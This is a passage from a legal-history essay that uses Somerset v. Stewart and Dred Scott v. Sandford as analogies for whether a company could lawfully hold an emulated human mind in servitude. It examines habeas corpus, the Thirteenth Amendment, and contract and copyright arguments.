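# Somerset, Dred Scott, Peonage and Indenture as Precedents for Protecting Emulated Minds from Slavery

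## Emulated minds, legal persons and the four historical episodes

An emulated mind, or upload, would be a running computer copy of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would. Nobody has made one. Its host, the person or company that controls the hardware and files it runs on, could put it to work, copy it, pause it or delete it, so some writers have asked whether such a copy could be a slave.

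No existing ban on slavery mentions emulations. A judge or legislator deciding whether such a ban covers them would look to older disputes over whom the law protects from forced labour. Four episodes in those disputes are the English case *Somerset v. Stewart* (1772), the American case *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Peonage Act of 1867, and the abolition of indentured labour in the British Empire, which took effect for Indian workers between 1917 and 1920.

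### What counts as an emulation

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches its target's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This difference would matter to a court because a chatbot imitating a dead relative might fool most witnesses.

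A model can have the right internal causes and still copy its original badly, so Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity to measure. The legal question is hardest for a faithful emulation, one that remembers the original's life and objects to things the original would have objected to. Their survey deliberately leaves aside consciousness and ethics, including whether such an emulation would feel anything.

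The Allen Institute's May 2026 article *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that researchers have built basic models of nearly all the neurons in a roundworm and in the fruit fly. The fly has about 140,000 neurons and a human has 86 billion, and the article describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

The current method of mapping a brain in enough detail for emulation destroys the brain. Technicians chemically fix the tissue after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice. Software traces the neurons from one image to the next. Unless the method changes, anyone who volunteers for a scan will be dead before the copy first runs.

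### A volunteer, a company and a copy

Suppose a volunteer signs an agreement with a company and dies, and the company scans the volunteer's brain. It puts the emulation to work on its clients' accounts. The company regards the emulation as a file it owns, because it paid for the scan, owns the servers and holds an agreement that gives it all rights in the data forever. The emulation remembers signing. After some months it asks to stop, and the company refuses.

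A copy's request to stop is less simple than a human worker's. A human can leave a job and go on living, but a copy that leaves may cease to run unless another host agrees to run it. "Stop" could mean an end to the work, a pause, a transfer or deletion, and a court would need to know which the copy wanted. If later scanning methods leave the volunteer alive, that person, who shares the copy's memories up to the day of the scan, might also speak for the copy or against it.

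The law scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin examined a similar situation in *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), a JURIST commentary on the television series *Upload*. A company called Horizen scans dying people and runs them in a digital afterlife. The protagonist accepts the terms of service on a hospital gurney and can then no longer work for pay, make a contract or own anything. Horizen owns whatever the uploads create. Marinotti and Lubin find parallels in real law. The US Copyright Office registers only works created by humans. In 2020 a court in Shenzhen found that stories from an AI system called Dreamwriter were original enough for copyright, and it gave the rights to Tencent, the company behind the system.

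Marinotti and Lubin's argument about contract bears more directly on the copy. They write that under California law, a court will enforce a take-it-or-leave-it contract unless its terms are overly harsh or one-sided, and that unequal bargaining power alone is not enough to defeat it. If judges do not regard an upload as a person, they will not see the terms as mistreating anyone, and the upload will have no remedy when the company breaks its own promises. Marinotti and Lubin conclude that ordinary copyright and contract law could bring back a form of servitude without anyone intending it. The series stipulates that uploads are not legal persons, so their essay traces what would follow from that status and leaves open whether a real court would impose it.

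### Persons, courts and precedents

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. A natural person is a human being as the law understands one. Corporations are legal persons but not natural ones. COHUBICOL's *Legal subject*, a glossary entry from a European research project on law and computing, instead uses "legal person" only for the non-human kind and calls the whole group "legal subjects". It compares the status to an avatar, a role that lets its bearer act in law, and adds that the bearer need not be a moral person. In practice the status means above all the capacity to sue and be sued, which the dictionary definition in FindLaw's *Legal Person* singles out. This capacity has not depended on the ability to suffer, since companies have it though they feel nothing, and enslaved people, who could suffer, mostly lacked it.

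American statutes do not settle whether an emulated mind is a person. In federal legislation, "person" includes corporations, partnerships and similar bodies as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise. The US immigration agency uses the word only for human beings, and acknowledges the difference in the glossary entry reproduced in Public.Law's *person*. Under another federal provision, reproduced in GovInfo's *"Person", "human being", "child", and "individual" as including born-alive infant*, those four words "shall include" every infant of the species *homo sapiens* born alive. Neither statute mentions emulations, but both only list what "person" includes, so a judge could read the word either way unless a legislature had already denied machines personhood, as some US states have begun to do.

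Common law is the law judges make when they decide cases that no statute settles. Positive law is law laid down by a legislature in statute or by a community through settled, recognised custom. Its traditional opposite is natural right, the idea that people hold certain claims whatever the lawbooks contain. The contrast matters to the copy because neither side may have a statute to rely on. Much then depends on whether the company must show positive law that allows it to hold a thinking being, or the copy must show positive law that makes it free.

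Habeas corpus is the classic way to force that issue. It is a court order requiring whoever holds a prisoner to give a lawful reason or release the prisoner. Someone else can apply on the prisoner's behalf, which helps a captive who cannot reach a lawyer. The volunteer's sister might apply for the copy, and the company hosting it would have to answer, but only if the judge first accepted that the copy was a prisoner.

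Both sides would then look for precedent. A ruling binds a court when it comes from a higher court in the same system and decides the same point. Rulings from other countries or from lower courts are at most persuasive, so a judge may follow them for their reasoning but need not. When the facts are new, lawyers argue by analogy, and the judge asks whether the reason behind the old ruling also applies to the new case. Only the holding, the part of a ruling that decides the case, is binding. Any other remark in an opinion is a dictum, which later courts may quote or ignore.

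No court has ruled on an emulation, so the old cases can help or hurt one only by analogy. *Somerset*, an English judgment of 1772, does not bind the US Supreme Court, and constitutional amendments have displaced *Dred Scott*. The Peonage Act and the end of indenture were not court rulings. A statute governs whatever falls within its words and has no holding to extend, so it is a precedent only in the everyday sense, as an example of how a legislature once dealt with a similar wrong.

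### The Thirteenth Amendment

For a copy running on American servers, the most important text is the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which the states ratified in December 1865. Its first section, as printed in Drexel University's *Amendment XIII*, bans slavery and involuntary servitude "within the United States, or any place subject to their jurisdiction", except as punishment for a crime "whereof the party shall have been duly convicted". Involuntary servitude is compelled labour short of outright slavery. The second section gives Congress the power to enforce the ban "by appropriate legislation".

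The Thirteenth Amendment bans two conditions, slavery and involuntary servitude, without naming a class of people it protects. The only individual it mentions is "the party", the convict in its exception for punishment of crime. The Fifth Amendment protects a "person" from losing life, liberty or property without due process of law, so an emulated mind would have to be a person before it could use that clause. Under the Thirteenth Amendment, it could start by arguing that its situation is slavery.

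It could make that argument against a private company, too. Most of the Constitution restrains only governments, but the Thirteenth Amendment forbids anyone from holding slaves. The National Constitution Center's *The 13th Amendment* describes this feature as unique in the document.

In *Hodges v. United States* (1906), the Supreme Court heard an appeal by three white men convicted of conspiring to drive eight Black workers from their jobs at an Arkansas lumber mill. Justice David Brewer's opinion describes the Thirteenth Amendment as "the denunciation of a condition" and denies that it favoured any particular people. It covered the slavery of an Italian or a Chinese worker as much as the slavery of an African. This reading helps the copy's case. But Brewer also wrote that the amendment "reaches every race and every individual", quoted an earlier opinion on the freedom of "all the human race",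 and took from Webster's dictionary a definition of slavery as the subjection "of one person to the will of another". That definition requires the enslaved party to be a person, so it raises again the question of whether the copy is one, which the amendment's wording seemed to avoid.

Brewer used the breadth of the words to reach a narrow result. He reasoned that if the amendment protects every race alike, counting each racially motivated wrong as slavery would move the protection of individual rights from the states to Congress. The Court held that the federal courts had no jurisdiction over the conspiracy and reversed the convictions. It overruled *Hodges* in 1968, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Hodges v. United States*. Yet the Court quoted the words about every race and individual again in 1976, according to a later legal opinion excerpted in vLex's *Reuben Hodges v. United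 States*. A lawyer for the copy could also quote them as persuasive reasoning, although *Hodges* is no longer binding.

Either side can use the amendment's drafting history. Congress took most of the amendment's language from the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Thirteenth Amendment*, an essay in the conservative think tank's guide to the Constitution, traces it further back to a draft by Thomas Jefferson. When Senator Charles Sumner objected to the wording in 1864, Senator Jacob Howard replied that courts had interpreted it repeatedly and the public understood it perfectly well. An opponent of the copy could argue that the public in 1864 understood it to mean the bondage of human beings. The copy's lawyer could answer that Congress chose a familiar phrase for the practice without adding a description of the victims. The essay's open questions include whether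 artificial intelligence will force a rethinking of what counts as an "enslaved person", a phrase that does not appear in the amendment.

### The four episodes

| Episode | Deciding body | Who sought protection | What was in dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Somerset v. Stewart*, 1772 | Court of King's Bench, London | James Somerset, an enslaved man brought to England from America | Whether English law let his master hold him and ship him abroad | The court ordered his release |
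| *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, 1857 | US Supreme Court | Dred Scott, an enslaved man who had lived on free soil | Whether a Black American could be a citizen and sue in federal court | Scott lost |
| Peonage Act, 1867 | US Congress | Workers bound to labour for a debt, notably in New Mexico | Whether their agreement made the arrangement lawful | Congress banned peonage |
| End of Indian indenture, 1917–1920 | Government of India and the British government | Indian workers under contract in the colonies, and campaigners in India | Whether a contract backed by criminal penalties was free labour | Recruitment stopped in 1917, and the last contracts in Fiji ended in 1920 |

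Somerset's case depended on local law, since the judges had to decide whether any English law supported his master's claim. *Dred Scott* concerned membership, and the majority ruled, in the Heritage Foundation essay's summary, that Black Americans were not and could not become citizens. Peonage, which is compelled labour to work off a debt, raised the question of consent, because many of the workers had agreed to the debt. Indenture raised a question about the nature of the contract, which bound a worker to an employer for a term of years. It looked like employment on paper, but a worker who broke it could go to prison.

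The copy would raise all four disputes again. The company can choose where to put its servers. No political community has recognised the copy as a member. The volunteer, not the copy, signed the agreement, which has no end date. The copy would also raise the question of whether the one asking for protection is a human being, which none of the four outcomes depended on.

*Somerset* supports the view that a court must release a captive unless the captor can cite a positive law that permits the captivity. *Dred Scott* reflects the opposite view, that only recognised members of a political community can claim its protection and that judges may not admit a new class on their own. The Peonage Act reflects the view that the law should ban the practice itself, regardless of who agreed to it. The end of indenture supports the view that unfree labour stops when organised political pressure makes it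 too difficult to maintain, regardless of legal doctrine.

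## The view that courts free anyone no law makes a slave: Somerset v. Stewart

The idea that a captor must point to a law permitting the captivity comes from a judgment of about two hundred words that Lord Mansfield, Chief Justice of the Court of King's Bench, delivered in London on 22 June 1772. Judges in England and America cited it or disapproved of it for nearly a hundred years.

### How the case reached the court

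Slave traders took James Somerset from Africa to the Americas in 1749, and Charles Steuart, a Scottish merchant in Norfolk, Virginia, bought him. Steuart, by then a senior customs official, took Somerset to England in 1769 (Van Cleve, 2006, *Somerset's Case and Its Antecedents in Imperial Perspective*). Somerset escaped two years later, but Steuart recaptured him and put him aboard the *Ann and Mary*, a ship lying in the Thames. Its captain, John Knowles, was to keep him in irons until the ship sailed and then take him to Jamaica for sale.

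Somerset's godparents, Thomas Walkin, Elizabeth Cade and John Marlow, asked Mansfield for a writ of habeas corpus. Van Cleve dates the writ to 28 November 1771, while the old law report reprinted in Famous Trials' *The Sommersett Case* dates the godparents' sworn statements to 3 December. Knowles brought Somerset before Mansfield on 9 December and gave his reasons for holding him, in an answer lawyers call the return.

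Both sides treated the dispute as a test case. Somerset's lawyers took no fee, and West Indian slave owners paid for Steuart's. Capel Lofft took notes in court, and his report, *Somerset v. Stewart*, is the main source for what the lawyers said. The report is imprecise on some details. For example, its text of the return puts the sale to Steuart in Jamaica, whereas Van Cleve's summary puts it in Virginia.

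### The Yorke-Talbot opinion and the older cases

Parliament never passed a statute establishing colonial-style slavery in England, and for a century judges had contradicted one another about whether English law recognised it. In *Butts v. Penny* (1677), the King's Bench let an owner sue over enslaved people in trover, a claim for the value of goods that someone has wrongly taken. The court reasoned that such people were "infidels" and that merchants bought and sold them as goods. Sir John Holt, Chief Justice from 1689 to 1710, rejected that reasoning in three later cases. According to Kaufmann's encyclopaedia entry *English Common Law, Slavery and* (2008), he did so because the common law did not regard Black people as different from anyone else. Holt said that a man could be a villein in England but not a slave. Villeins were medieval serfs who owed their lord lifelong service, and by Holt's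 time there were none left.

Slave owners got a much better answer in January 1729 from Philip Yorke, the Attorney General, and Charles Talbot, the Solicitor General. In their opinion, an enslaved person who came to Britain or Ireland from the West Indies did not become free, with or without baptism. They said the master kept his property in the person and could legally force the person to return to the plantations. *Confronting the Yorke-Talbot Slavery Opinion and its legacy within English law*, an article from the London barristers' chambers Gatehouse Chambers, points out that the two men cited no authority and gave no reasons, and that much of their opinion contradicted Holt's cases.

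The opinion was legal advice and bound no court, but it carried weight because of who had signed it. Yorke and Talbot each became Lord Chancellor, and in 1749 Yorke, by then Lord Hardwicke, upheld the opinion from the bench in *Pearne v. Lisle*, a dispute over the hire of fourteen enslaved people.

Historians disagree about who asked for it. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson blamed planters and merchants. The historian Travis Glasson argues that churchmen around the philosopher George Berkeley wanted it so they could assure slave owners that baptism would not free the people they held. Gatehouse Chambers finds only circumstantial evidence for either account.

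Yorke, later Lord Hardwicke, had been Mansfield's mentor, which made it awkward for Mansfield to reject the opinion outright. Instead, he belittled it. He told the court that Yorke and Talbot had given it after dinner at Lincoln's Inn, when people might not take a point "with much accuracy", though no source from 1729 mentions a dinner.

### Two readings of legal silence

Francis Hargrave, a junior barrister who had volunteered for Somerset's side, built his argument on villeinage, the one form of lifelong bondage English law had recognized. The law had rules for villeinage, including how a lord could prove that someone was his villein. Hargrave reasoned that if the law had ever permitted a second form of bondage, it would have supplied "remedies and powers" for it too. Since it had supplied none, he called the silence of the laws "the most violent presumption against" slavery in England.

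James Wallace, for Steuart, drew the opposite conclusion from the same absence of law. People bought slaves in Africa for the West Indies, he said, "not because of positive law, but there being no law against it". He said he knew of no law against slavery in England either, and that nobody on the other side had tried to prove one.

Wallace relied on a respectable principle, that people may do whatever the law does not forbid. The principle works for ordinary purchases, such as buying a horse. But Steuart was having a man chained up and shipped abroad, which English law forbade unless he could justify it. The principle also applied to Somerset, who was free to walk away unless some law stopped him. When the law is silent, the principle therefore favours whichever man's freedom the judge starts from, and Hargrave needed the judges to start from Somerset's.

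Wallace's colleague John Dunning argued more narrowly, disclaiming any right to kill or sell Somerset in England and asking only for his service. He said English law already compelled people to work without their consent, since parishes bound out poor children as apprentices, magistrates put idle people to work and the army took men by force in times of danger. He added that when the legislature found such a relation in existence, it supported it without asking how it had begun. Serjeant William Davy replied for Somerset that special English statutes authorized the compulsory apprenticeships and service. Dunning could cite no such statute for slavery, so these examples weakened his case.

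Another of Somerset's lawyers, Mr Alleyne, distinguished natural relations, which hold everywhere, from municipal ones, which exist only where local law creates them. He argued that slavery was municipal, so it lapsed when master and slave entered a country without such a law. The judges approved the distinction and gave the example of marriage. A marriage properly entered into was valid everywhere, but a parent's powers over the children varied from place to place.

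### Mansfield's demand for positive law

Mansfield preferred not to decide the case. He said that five or six similar disputes had ended in agreement, and that Steuart could end this one by freeing Somerset. He also worried aloud that a ruling for Somerset could cost slave owners £700,000, if there were 14,000 enslaved people in England worth £50 each. But the planters wanted an answer, and one newspaper reported that they had made Steuart promise not to settle.

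The form of the writ shaped the ruling because courts of the time generally accepted the facts in a captor's return. The judges therefore only had to decide whether those facts legally justified holding Somerset. Knowles had stated that slaves were property under the laws of Virginia and Jamaica, that Somerset had left Steuart's service and refused to go back, and that Steuart wanted him kept for sale abroad.

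Mansfield found this insufficient. "So high an act of dominion", he said, needed the backing of the law of the country where the master used it, in this case England. He called slavery so odious "that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law". He could not say that English law allowed or approved what Steuart had done, so he ordered Somerset's release.

Mansfield therefore required Steuart to find a law supporting slavery, whereas on Wallace's approach Somerset would have lost unless his lawyers could find a law against it. Van Cleve reads Mansfield as also accepting custom, but only if it was so old that nobody could say when it began. He considers this requirement new, because English judges had treated slavery as an ordinary question about property for the previous century.

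Van Cleve finds a likely source for the idea in *Harrison v. Evans*, which the House of Lords heard in 1767. The City of London had been fining Protestant dissenters for refusing public offices that a statute barred them from holding. Mansfield argued that no one could derive religious persecution from reason or "the fitness of things", and that it "can only stand upon positive law". Five years later he applied the same test to slavery.

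The test also explains why Mansfield twice told the merchants to apply to Parliament. If judges could not create slavery by reasoning, its supporters needed legislation. Their motion in the House of Commons failed on procedural grounds on 25 May 1772, four weeks before the judgment. Van Cleve suspects that Mansfield also wanted to keep slavery cases out of the courts, because a final ruling for either side could have inflamed the quarrel with the American colonies.

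Mansfield's advice to the merchants shows a limit of the view that grew out of his judgment. A captive freed because no law permits the captivity is safe only until a legislature passes one. He called slavery odious, but he never suggested that Parliament lacked the power to allow it.

### The competing texts of the judgment

Several newspapers said Mansfield had written down his judgment, but nobody has found the manuscript. Wiecek (1974), in *Somerset*, favoured Lofft's version. The legal historian James Oldham later compared five texts and preferred a manuscript copy of notes by John Balguy, a junior barrister. Van Cleve prefers a detailed account that the *London Evening Post* printed within three days. He argues that Mansfield could easily have had it corrected, that another judge's notes on the case support it, and that a spokesman for the Barbados planters relied on it in a pamphlet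 attacking the decision. These are good reasons, but they don't guarantee that the account gives Mansfield's exact words.

The texts differ on a point that would matter to an emulation. In the newspaper version, Mansfield said that "courts of justice" could not now introduce slavery by mere reasoning from natural or political principles. In Balguy's version, he said that slavery could never rest on such principles anywhere, and Lofft's wording is similar. Because the newspaper text limits what judges may do, a lawyer for the copy could use it to argue that no judge may create a new form of bondage from existing rules on property and employment, even if those rules seem to fit.

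### What the court decided and what the public heard

The court held only that a master could not seize an enslaved person in England and take them abroad by force, and that habeas corpus was available to prevent it. Mansfield said in 1785 that the case had gone no further than that. But the public believed he had abolished slavery in England, and some newspapers encouraged the belief. The *Manchester Mercury* reported him as saying that every slave brought into the country ought to be free. The same report added that an owner could still sue anyone who took the enslaved person into service, which is hard to reconcile with freedom.

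Most recent historians think that Mansfield did not mean to free anyone except Somerset. Davy and Hargrave had argued at length that arrival in England made a slave free, but Mansfield did not address the argument. Van Cleve concludes that Mansfield left Black servants in England in "near slavery", in which they owed involuntary service but had some protection from violence and could not be shipped away.

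Historians also disagree about how much of this Mansfield intended. Wiecek wrote in a later book that Mansfield had shaped American thinking about slavery "unwittingly". Van Cleve thinks Mansfield was deliberately ambiguous, because he had six months to consider the judgment and had said in an earlier case that he would rather leave the status of slaves uncertain. Much of Van Cleve's evidence is what Mansfield did not say, so his case is partly an argument from silence.

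The legal standing of the famous sentence about positive law is uncertain. Van Cleve calls it a holding, but he also points out that it covered slavery in every country, which the judges did not need to decide to free Somerset in England. Its application to England was the reason Steuart lost, but a strict lawyer could dismiss its application to the colonies as dictum.

### England after 1772

Some officials acted on the popular reading. In 1774 the magistrate John Wilkes discharged an enslaved man and advised him to sue his former master for fourteen years' wages. Other people ignored even the narrow holding. Kaufmann records that a Mrs Allen took Grace Jones back to Antigua against her will as late as 1823, which led to the case of *The Slave, Grace*.

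The courts were unreliable. In 1799 a court refused John Hamlet habeas corpus, and he had to return to his master, a Jamaica trader. In 1812 the King's Bench refused the writ for ten Black crewmen on a Portuguese merchant ship in Cornwall. During a trial in 1771, Mansfield mentioned that he had even used the writ to deliver slaves to their owners.

Charlotte Howe's case shows how little a person could gain from being released from slavery. A Captain Howe had brought her to England as a slave, and she later asked the parish of Thames Ditton for poor relief. A parish owed relief only to people with a legal settlement there. In 1785 Mansfield ruled that she had none, because Parliament had never considered slaves when it made the Poor Laws.

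In both cases Mansfield faced a gap in the law. The gap helped Somerset because Steuart needed a law to hold him, but it defeated Howe because she needed one to make the parish support her. Requiring positive law can stop someone from using force, but it does not oblige anyone to provide food or shelter. Slavery became unlawful throughout the empire only through a statute Parliament passed in 1833.

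### A habeas petition for the copy

None of these historians discusses emulations, so applying their work to the copy is extrapolation. Suppose the company runs the copy in a country whose judges follow *Somerset* and whose legislature has passed no law on emulated minds. The copy has asked to stop work, and the company is preparing to move it to servers abroad.

The volunteer's sister files the petition. If a court follows the 1771 precedent, when Somerset's godparents petitioned for him, she need not show that she is the copy's next of kin. But she would find it harder than they did to get evidence. The godparents could swear that Somerset was in irons aboard a named ship. She would have to show that the copy was running, where it was running and that it objected, and the company controls every channel through which the copy could tell her.

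If the judge issued the writ, the company would have to produce the copy. Knowles had only one James Somerset to bring to court, but the company could connect one instance of the copy to a screen in the courtroom while another kept working on clients' accounts. The order would therefore have to name every running instance and every stored file.

In its return, the company might first cite copyright. This answer is stronger than it looks, because copyright comes from statute, which is positive law. Wallace made a similar argument, relying on one Act that made West Indian property liable for debts and another that transferred slaves from one trading company to another. In Van Cleve's reading, Mansfield's ruling necessarily rejected the claim that such Acts authorised slavery in England. But the Colonial Debts Act of 1732, which listed "Negroes" alongside houses and land, applied only to the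 American plantations, whereas a copyright statute would apply in the country where the company was holding the copy.

The sister would have to argue from what copyright permits. Copyright lets an owner stop other people from copying a work, but it doesn't cover making the work do a job or confining it when it refuses. Van Cleve thinks Mansfield may have meant that a law must *clearly* authorise treating a person in ways that only a slave could be treated. A statute written for books, films and computer programs would fail that test. But if the judge asked only whether some statute made the copy property, the company would probably win.

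Ownership of the hardware and software is a weaker answer. Nobody in 1772 suggested that Knowles could keep Somerset because he commanded the ship. Mansfield accepted that a contract for the sale of a slave was valid in England and that the courts would enforce the price. He distinguished Somerset's case because "the person of the slave himself" was the object of the enquiry. By the same reasoning, a judge could enforce a sale of the copy's files between two companies and still refuse to let the buyer hold the copy. That refusal would not oblige anyone to keep the copy running, however, and Howe's case does not support a claim by the copy for server time.

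The company's best answer is the licence that the volunteer signed. *Somerset* does not defeat that answer, because Steuart "advances no claim on contract", as Mansfield put it. Hargrave had stressed that Steuart had no deed in evidence, and Dunning cited an old case in which, he said, a contract to serve for life had failed only because there was no formal document. Both points help the company, because it has a signed licence.

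Somerset's lawyers had prepared for a claim of this kind, although the court never ruled on their arguments. Alleyne said that a man cannot sign away all his rights "without ceasing to be a man". Hargrave doubted that English law would let anyone contract to serve for life, and added that if such a contract could not bind the parents, it certainly could not bind their children. If the copy counts as the volunteer, it can use Alleyne's argument. If it counts as someone new, who came into existence after the signing, its position is closer to that of the children in Hargrave's argument, and the company has to explain how a dead person's signature binds it.

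Even if the sister defeated all three answers, the narrow holding would only entitle her to an order against moving the copy abroad. To stop the work, the judge would have to apply Mansfield's broader statement about positive law to every kind of compulsion, which Mansfield avoided doing for the thousands of Black servants then in England.

### Whether the copy is someone who can be held

The company has a simpler return available, and Steuart's lawyers never tried it. It can say that it is holding nobody.

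The two sides argued about what the law allowed another man to do to Somerset. No one in court disputed that he was a human being or that a writ could bring him before the judges. In his return, Knowles described slaves as "goods and chattels", but he also stated that Somerset had left his master and refused to serve, which only a person can do. Dunning, arguing for Steuart, called Somerset "the unfortunate man".

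Earlier courts had been less willing to concede this. Kaufmann reads *Butts v. Penny* as treating Africans who were not Christians as "essentially non-men". Holt's decisions had largely ended that argument by 1772, though not in every kind of case. In 1783 a jury treated 132 Africans, whom the crew of the slave ship *Zong* had thrown overboard, as insured cargo. Somerset benefited from an earlier dispute over whether the law should class people like him as men or as merchandise. No judge has yet made similar rulings about emulations.

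Without such a ruling, a court cannot apply Mansfield's test. If the copy is a person, the company must find a law that permits it to hold the copy, and it may well fail. If the copy is a thing, the company needs no such law, just as a library needs no statute to keep books. The sister will argue that no law makes the copy a thing, and the company will argue that no law makes it a person. Hargrave and Wallace likewise each claimed that the law's silence favored his side, but the rule Mansfield used to choose between them assumed that the captive was a man.

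The procedure in *Somerset* helps the sister a little more than the doctrine does. Mansfield issued the writ on three sworn statements, then spent six months considering whether the detention was lawful. A judge could likewise order the company to answer and wait until the hearing to decide what the copy is. The sister could also argue that, because slavery is so odious, the company should have to prove that the copy is not a person. This would extend the case, because Mansfield made the captor show a law that allowed the detention but was never asked who bears the burden of proof when the captive's nature is in doubt. A cautious judge could still refuse the writ at the outset, an obstacle that lawyers citing *Somerset* on behalf of animals have met.

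The company could also cite the newspaper text of the judgment in its favor. Its lawyers would argue that if judges may not introduce slavery by reasoning from general principles, they may not introduce a new class of persons that way either. Mansfield did not say this, and a judge could answer that creating a power to hold someone is a graver step than giving them a hearing. But the company would be asking the judge to leave the matter to the legislature, and Mansfield himself had advised the merchants to take their case to Parliament.

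## The view that only recognised members can claim protection: Dred Scott v. Sandford

Asking judges to leave the claims of a new group to lawmakers has a notorious precedent in Dred Scott v. Sandford. On 6 March 1857, the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that Dred Scott could not sue for his freedom in a federal court, because no descendant of enslaved Africans could be an American citizen. Chief Justice Roger Taney, writing for the Court, said that the justice of this exclusion was a question for "the political or lawmaking power".

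### Sandford's plea

In 1834 an army surgeon, Dr Emerson, took Scott from Missouri to a military post in the free state of Illinois, and two years later to Fort Snelling, in territory where Congress had banned slavery. There Scott married Harriet, whom Emerson had bought from another officer. Emerson brought the couple and their daughter Eliza back to Missouri in 1838, and later sold the family to John Sandford of New York. Both sides agreed on these facts, which appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's official report of *Dred Scott v. Sandford*.

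The Missouri Supreme Court had already ruled against Scott, so he tried the federal courts, which can hear only certain kinds of cases, including disputes between citizens of different states (diversity jurisdiction). Scott sued Sandford for assaulting him, Harriet and their two daughters, and stated that he was a citizen of Missouri and Sandford a citizen of New York.

Sandford first filed a plea in abatement, an objection that the court should not hear the case whatever its merits. He argued that Scott was not a citizen of Missouri because he was of African descent and his ancestors had come to America as slaves. Scott demurred, meaning he accepted those facts but denied that they mattered in law. The trial court agreed with Scott in April 1854. Sandford then pleaded that Scott was his property and that he had only "gently laid his hands upon him". In May the judge told the jury that the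 law was on Sandford's side, and the jury found for him.

Scott had therefore won on citizenship but lost on freedom. When Scott took the case to the Supreme Court, Taney reopened the question of citizenship. He held that Sandford's plea was valid and that the trial court had no power to hear the suit. He reversed that court's judgment, which had favoured Sandford, and ordered it to dismiss the case "for want of jurisdiction", which left the Scotts enslaved.

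Modern summaries often say that Scott lacked standing. Teaching American History's introduction to *Dred Scott v. Sandford* does so, and John Jay College's *Focal Case Summary Dred Scott v. Sandford* uses the word just before explaining that the Court lacked jurisdiction. The term is imprecise, because in federal law today a plaintiff has standing if the defendant caused an injury that a court can put right. Scott would have passed that test, since Sandford agreed that he had imprisoned the family, but the Court objected to who Scott was.

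The label also obscures how much depended on the type of court and claim. Scott's earlier suit in a Missouri state court had not required him to be a citizen of a different state from his opponent. Congress did not give federal courts a general power to hear cases arising under federal law until 1875, and that power does not depend on the parties' citizenship.

### Taney's argument

Taney asked whether the descendants of enslaved Africans belonged to the political community that the Constitution created. He treated "the people of the United States" and "citizens" as names for that community, and he looked for its members among those whom the states recognised as citizens when they adopted the Constitution. In his view, a state could later give anyone the rights of a citizen within its own borders, but it could not make that person a citizen of the United States.

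As historical evidence, Chief Justice Taney cited colonial laws from Maryland and Massachusetts that punished marriage between white and Black people, and two clauses of the Constitution, one protecting the slave trade until 1808 and the other requiring the return of people who escaped from slavery. He conceded that the Declaration of Independence, with its claim that all men are created equal, "would seem to embrace the whole human family". But he reasoned that its framers could not have meant this, because their conduct would then have contradicted their principles. This inference is weak because people often write down principles they do not live by.

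Taney's argument rested on a racist premise. He wrote that white people of the founding era had considered Black people, free or enslaved, an inferior order with "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". He presented this as a report of past opinion, but then used it to set the legal meaning of "people" and "citizens", words that mention no race, and so imposed it on everyone of African descent living in 1857.

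Taney did not state the principle behind the membership view's lasting appeal until after this. He wrote that the Constitution "must be construed now as it was understood at the time of its adoption". He argued that if the public now thought better of Black Americans, it could amend the text. A court that changed the text's meaning on its own would become "the mere reflex of the popular opinion or passion of the day".

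### Curtis's reply

Justices Benjamin Curtis and John McLean dissented. In *The Dissent of Justices Benjamin Curtis and John McLean*, Curtis largely accepted Taney's framing of the question. He too asked who had been a citizen when the states adopted the Constitution, but he found that Taney had the facts wrong.

Under the Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, free native-born descendants of African slaves were citizens of New Hampshire, Massachusetts, New York, New Jersey and North Carolina. Those who met the ordinary qualifications could vote on the same terms as white citizens, and some had presumably voted on whether to adopt the Constitution. Curtis thought it would be strange if the Constitution took citizenship away from some of the people who had established it.

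He also showed that the Continental Congress had rejected a racial limit in June 1778, when South Carolina's delegates proposed adding the word "white" to the clause of the Articles of Confederation that gave the "free inhabitants" of each state the privileges of citizens in the others. Two states voted for the change, eight voted against it, and one delegation was split.

Some people objected that if Black Americans were citizens, they would have to be allowed to vote and hold office everywhere. Curtis answered that citizenship did not depend on having any particular right, since women and children were citizens and most of them could not vote. Taney had argued that Black Americans could not be fellow citizens because of the ways white Americans degraded them, but Curtis's examples showed that this did not follow.

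Curtis used Taney's method and reached the opposite result, so one can reject the decision and still hold that constitutional words keep their original meaning. His dissent also shows that a court can expel people while claiming only to decline to admit them, since on his evidence free Black Americans had been members for seventy years.

### The second ruling, on slavery in the territories

Taney decided that the trial court could not hear the case, then considered whether Scott had become free at Fort Snelling. This depended on the Missouri Compromise of 1820, in which Congress had prohibited slavery in the lands bought from France north of latitude 36°30′, except in Missouri.

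The Constitution lets Congress make "all needful rules and regulations" for federal territory. Taney confined that clause to land the United States had held or claimed at the end of the Revolutionary War. Congress could govern territory acquired later, he said, but it had to respect citizens' property rights there as it did elsewhere. He declared that the Constitution "distinctly and expressly affirmed" a right of property in slaves. He concluded that Congress could not stop a slaveholder from taking slaves into a territory, so its ban was void.

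The Constitution does not support the words "distinctly and expressly". McLean pointed out that it refers to slaves as persons and that James Madison had taken care to keep out any suggestion that human beings could be property. Curtis returned to the principle of *Somerset*, writing that slavery was contrary to natural right and that only local law could create it. He argued that the Constitution described the enslaved as held to service in a state "under the laws thereof", so a master who settled in a place without such laws should lose his claim.

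Curtis also argued that the majority could not decide the merits after finding that the Court lacked jurisdiction, and he refused to treat an opinion on a question "not legitimately before it" as binding. Taney argued that a slave could not be a citizen either, so Scott's claim to freedom also bore on jurisdiction. This is a respectable technical answer, but it was a weak basis for striking down an Act of Congress in a case the Court was ordering dismissed.

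The ruling remains an example of judicial overreach. A 2025 federal appeals opinion, excerpted in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* on the case index Go Syfert, traces "substantive due process" to the ruling. Under this doctrine, the guarantee of due process limits what laws may do as well as the procedures for applying them.

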